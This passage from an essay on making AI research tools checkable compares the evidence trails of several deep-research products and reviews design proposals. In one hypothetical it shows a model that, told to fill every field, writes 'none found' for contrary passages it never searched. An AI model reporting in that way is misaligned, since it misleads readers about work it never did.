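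Even a crude guide to uncertainty can help. Kosmos, a research system from Edison Scientific, analyses a dataset and searches the literature for hours before writing its reports. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025, *Kosmos*) had scientists assess 102 statements from three reports.

| Basis of the statement | Share accurate | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
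| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All statements | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Synthesis statements made up 19% of all statements but 38% of the errors (8 of 21, with counts worked out from the percentages). A reader who checked only those statements would find errors about twice as often as one who checked statements at random. There were only 19 synthesis statements, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%, but the pattern fits the earlier finding that errors often enter when a tool combines sources.

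### When to withhold a conclusion

Sometimes a tool should give the evidence without a conclusion. Let *p* be the probability that a conclusion is right, *B* the benefit of acting on it if it is right and *L* the loss if it is wrong. Stating the conclusion is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means that

*p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*)

If moving the school day for no benefit would do a school four times as much harm as better grades would do it good, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%. Earlier, treating S1 and S2 as equally strong evidence left C2 at only 50%, so the tool should not write "Grades rise". It should still report both results, because a head teacher may have to decide anyway.

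The tool rarely has values for *B* and *L*. It could ask what the report is for, or set a stricter threshold for subjects such as medicine. It should also hold back a main conclusion if it has not yet searched for contrary evidence. But if the threshold is too strict, a reader who keeps getting "unclear" may turn to a less careful tool.

### Marking what is missing

Some fields of a record will be empty, and the reader needs to know why. The tool could use a few fixed labels:

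- "Not recorded" means that the tool kept no log of the step.
- "Withheld" means that the information exists but the model's provider does not release it.
- "Not accessible" means that the tool could not open the source.
- "Not checked" means that no person or program has examined the entry.

Suppose S2 is behind a paywall and the tool has read only an abstract about sleep. A model told to complete every field might write "none found" in the field for contrary passages, and the reader would think the tool had searched for them. If software instead writes "S2: full text not accessible" when the download fails, the reader knows which source to check. The model should not be able to overwrite that label.

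### What existing tools show

The makers of research tools describe different parts of this design. The table draws on their documentation and announcements, mostly from 2026. Products change quickly and help pages leave things out, so a tool marked "none described" may still have the feature.

| Tool | Evidence for a claim | Record of the work | Updates and versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT deep research | Citations or source links | Editable plan, sources used, activity history | None described |
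| Gemini Deep Research | Citations | Editable plan, sources read and sources used | None described |
| Claude Research | Citations | None described | None described |
| Elicit | Links to the exact passage, table or figure | Plan, searches, reasons for excluding papers | Scheduled updates, and version history on some team plans |
| Kosmos | A paper or a file of analysis code (2025 version) | Progress website, and one about its thinking on request (2026 version) | Emails about new papers |

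None of this documentation describes a confidence rating for each claim or a standard list of the evidence against it.

OpenAI's help page, as of November 2026, describes the fullest process record among the three general chatbots. Users can limit the search to chosen websites and interrupt it to change its focus. The activity history can contain details that affect how readers should interpret the report. TechFinitive's *ChatGPT Deep Research just got a lot more useful for businesses* describes a request for data on people aged 35 to 50. The log showed that sources used different age bands and that the tool would substitute the closest ones, such as 35 to 54 for data from the British regulator Ofcom. A note about that substitution belongs next to the figures it affects, because many readers will never open the log.

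As of January 2026, users can edit the research plan and choose sources such as their own email, according to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*. Sridhar and Selvan (2025) explain in *How Deep Research Works* that Google's tool listed the sources it had read separately from those it had used in the report. Readers can compare the two lists to find a study that the tool read but did not use. Like a PRISMA diagram, the lists would not reveal the missing result in S2.

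Anthropic's *Use research on Claude* promises "easy-to-check citations so you can trust Claude's findings". The experiments described earlier are a reason for caution, because they showed that citations can raise trust even when hardly anyone opens them. Anthropic also notes that Research turns on extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before answering, but that reasoning is still the model's own account of its work.

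Elicit, a tool for scientific and medical research, comes closest to the full claim record. Its *Research Agent* page describes links from every claim to the supporting passage, table or figure. For systematic reviews, Elicit records the searches, attaches a quote to each screening decision and exports a PRISMA diagram. It combines keyword searches, which others can repeat exactly, with a search by meaning, which finds more papers but is harder to reproduce. Elicit shows a reason for each excluded paper, and users can override that reason. According to Elicit, the software uses the first strict criterion the paper failed as the reason, so a paper that failed several may show only one.

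Since September 2026, users have been able to schedule searches that update earlier work, according to Elicit (2026). The version history comes with shared sessions, which require one of the two plans for organisations.

An independent test suggests that Elicit's supporting quotes and reasoning are less stable than its answers. In *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, researchers repeated the same extractions from different accounts. The extracted values matched in 90% of cases, but the quotes matched in only 46% and the reasoning in 30%. In a mode meant to be more accurate, the figures fell to 77%, 10% and 0%.

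A paper may state its sample size in several places, so running the tool again can return a different quote that is also correct. The tool has to save the original quote, because a second run will often not recover the evidence that the first reader saw. In the same test, instructions tuned on one set of papers tended to be less accurate on new papers.

In the 2025 version of Kosmos, which has since changed its approach, every statement in a report cited either a paper or a notebook containing the code and its output. This made numerical results easy to trace, but a statement that combines a paper with an analysis also needs an explanation of why the two together justify the conclusion. The scientists who assessed 102 of the statements did not see the cited code or papers, so their test measured accuracy, not whether the links helped anyone check the statements.

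White, Skarlinski and colleagues (2026), in *How We Built Kosmos*, call that version "legacy". The new version is an agent that writes code and works with the user through chat. A user who wants to understand the agent's thinking asks it to make a website explaining that thinking. The website may be clearer than a log, but unless software builds it from saved records, it is a narrated trail written after the work. Edison Scientific's *How to use the Edison platform* also promises "full reasoning traces", which have the same weakness if they consist of the model's own explanations.

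Two other tools focus on the link between answer and source. Google's NotebookLM mainly answers questions about documents the user has chosen, so an answer can miss a study the user never added. Its citations open the quoted passage. Asta, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), searches scientific papers and shows excerpts behind the citations in its reports.

### Design proposals from 2026

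Two papers from 2026 propose broader designs. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (Hua, April 2026) argues that as AI makes writing easier, checking becomes the main limit on office work. It proposes seven "verification primitives", or basic parts of an interface for checking.

| Primitive | What it would provide |
|---|---|
| Contribution provenance | A record of what the person and the model each wrote |
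| Claim-level evidence mapping | A path from each claim to its source, or a notice that it came from the model's training |
| Contrastive verification views | Alternative answers side by side |
| Critical-friction checkpoints | A demand for a stated reason at high-risk moments |
| Role-based ratification workflows | Separate powers to draft, review, approve and sign |
| Persistent verification memory | A record of who checked what and what doubt remains |
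| Scaffolded composition modes | Ways to start from an outline, a critique or the evidence |

The record for C2 already includes much of the evidence mapping and the verification memory. Side-by-side answers need more caution because several answers from one model can share the same mistake.

Hua did not build or test these parts. The PaperTrail experiment is relevant to evidence mapping, and the studies of cognitive forcing are relevant to checkpoints, but both had mixed results. Hua also accepts that organisations may prefer to have one model check another and show people only the doubtful cases. A claim record would still be useful then, because the checking model needs the passages and a person needs to know what that model examined.

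In November, Conklin and North proposed "provenance descent", the route described earlier that leads step by step from an answer to its evidence. The three depths for C2 follow a similar path. They also proposed an "assumption ledger", a list of claims that later parts of a conversation reuse. Users could endorse or dispute each entry, and the ledger would separate what a person stated from what the model inferred. The substituted age bands in ChatGPT's log would fit well in such a ledger. In the school example, the ledger might contain "grades means exam results, not teachers' marks".

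Conklin and North's prototype already lets users navigate between linked passages. The features that would change what the model uses next are still proposals, and they have not yet reported results from users. They plan to compare their workspace with ordinary chat and with chat that shows the raw reasoning, using both correct and incorrect advice. They also propose comparing it with a simpler tool for editing reasoning. They say their case would be weaker if the workspace helped little more than that tool, even if users preferred the workspace.

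SpheriCity, the chatbot for reports on city waste, is a working example with a question panel, a structured answer and a panel of page-level evidence. Qayyum and colleagues had six experts rate its answers to 13 questions. The answers were prepared in advance, and the experts did not use the tool live. They said they valued transparent sources, but the study does not show whether the evidence panel helps them find errors.

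### Cost, delay and clutter

Building claim records takes extra computing. Suppose a full set adds $2 to the cost of a report and cuts the time to check a claim from five minutes to one. If a reader's time is worth $30 an hour, the four minutes saved are worth $2, so the records pay for themselves once the reader checks one claim. If only one reader in four checks a claim, and each checks only one, the records cost four times what they save.

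A tool can reduce the overhead by building full records only for its main conclusions. It can assemble the card when a reader opens it, but it has to save the passages and notes while it works. *Scientist One* describes a Google research system that maintains a chain from each claim to its evidence throughout its work. Elicit responds to the objection about overhead by arguing that reviewers who have to search papers for each value lose much of the time that AI saved them.

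Delay is a related problem. Sridhar and Selvan recall that the first version of Google's tool had to finish in about five minutes because the company lacked the chips to run it longer. The team was unsure whether people would wait several minutes for a chatbot, but reports a positive response. Google now says its tool usually takes 5 to 10 minutes, while Edison Scientific says a Kosmos report takes about 12 hours. People will evidently wait for some kinds of work, but these accounts come from the companies and do not show how long people would wait for better checking alone.

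A tool could deliver the simpler claims first and mark the others "search for contrary evidence still running". But readers may copy a provisional conclusion and never return for the final one, so for important claims it is safer to withhold the conclusion until the search ends and then notify the user.

Designers usually reduce clutter by splitting information into layers, and PaperTrail's low usability rating shows the risk of putting too much on one screen. But layers work only if the sentence that gives the answer also states the most important uncertainty.

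### Commercial pressure

A company may lose customers if its tool answers "unclear" while a rival's gives a quick, confident answer. The company also pays for the computing, while readers get the benefit of easier checking. Anthropic warns that its Research feature may also use up users' limits faster than ordinary chat.

Companies can also choose flattering numbers. Rodriques and Hinks (2025) wrote in *Kosmos*, Edison's launch announcement, that 79.4% of the system's conclusions were accurate. That figure covers every kind of statement in the test, including plain results of data analysis. For synthesis, which is closer to what most people mean by a conclusion, the figure was 57.9%. They were open about other weaknesses, including that Kosmos often pursues findings that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant.

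Displayed measures of effort can have a similar effect. Sridhar and Selvan noticed that some users tried to maximize the number of websites Google's tool visited, and a few got it into the thousands. A company that competes on this number has a reason to make its agent open more pages, whether or not those pages help. The number of independent studies behind a claim would be more informative and harder to inflate.

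Some customers will pay for evidence. Rodriques and Hinks presented traceability as a selling point for a system that cost $200 a run at launch, and Elicit sells its tools to drug companies that have to defend their decisions. Hua expects this demand to last in medicine, law and finance even if AI becomes very accurate, because regulators require human review and professionals remain liable for mistakes. That prediction gives companies serving those fields a reason to keep good records.

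The incentive is weaker in the consumer market. Overconfidence can reduce users' trust in a company once they discover an error, as Warren and colleagues' experiment showed, but many errors in research reports stay hidden. Independent audits that publish error rates for each type of claim would give consumers a better basis for comparing tools than speed and polish.
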